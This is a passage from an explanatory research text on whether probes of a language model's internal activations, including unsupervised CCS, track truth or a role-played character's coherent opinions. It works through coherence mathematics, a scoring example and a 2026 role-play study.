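The conditional probes had also learned from labelled conditionals, so their coherence is not evidence about rules not used in training. In a second version of the method, Dies and colleagues found that "x and P" and "P and x" produced different estimates, although the two mean the same thing.

### Coherent falsehoods

A language model that plays a character may represent both the truth and that character's opinions. If those opinions are consistent, a probe that reads them passes every test of coherence. This follows from Hess and Levine's mathematics, in which a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of possible worlds, meaning ways of making every statement true or false without contradiction. Ten logically unrelated statements have 2¹⁰ such worlds, only one of which is actual. Additional rules exclude impossible worlds,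 but a probe that reads the character's consistent opinions would still pass.

A theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine use, leads to the same conclusion from the side of accuracy. Moving from an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set improves the score whatever turns out to be true. For the output of 0.9 and 0.8, score each probability by its squared distance from the truth:

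| | Penalty if "Yes" is right | Penalty if "No" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent: 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Nearest coherent pair: 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| Improvement | 0.245 | 0.245 |

The improvement is the same in both columns, so becoming coherent cannot show which answer is right.

Held-out rules can still exclude some rivals, because real opinions are often inconsistent. Suppose one of three people accepts both A and B, another accepts only A, and the third accepts only B. Most of them accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B". A probe that outputs 1 for whatever the majority accepts and 0 for everything else would therefore break the rules. The rules would not exclude a probe that represents popular belief in more detail by outputting the share of people who accept each statement. Those shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent because each person's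 opinions are.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested how much a character's opinions affect truth probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and applied probes trained on labelled statements to false claims that the figure would have believed, for example that light travels through an aether. When a prompt made the model play a character, its answers changed but the probes' scores changed little.

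Training had a larger effect in some cases. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training on answers given in character raised the false claims' scores by 0.05, and a more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. The claims scored 0.43 after the lighter training, so they must have started at about 0.38. The probes therefore scored once-respectable errors well above ordinary falsehoods even without role-play, perhaps because probes respond partly to how plausible a claim is.

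These results show that a probe trained with labels can distinguish truth from a prompted character's opinion. Because the labels determined which of the two the probe learned, the results do not show that CCS, which is trained without labels, would learn truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt on conceptual grounds that CCS would find a language model's beliefs even if the model had them. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), makes coherence only one of four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. Testing accuracy requires labels. Use means that the model uses the representation to compute its output, and researchers can test this without labels by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. But a model that plays Darwin also uses Darwin's opinions,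 so a representation of those opinions could be both coherent and in use.
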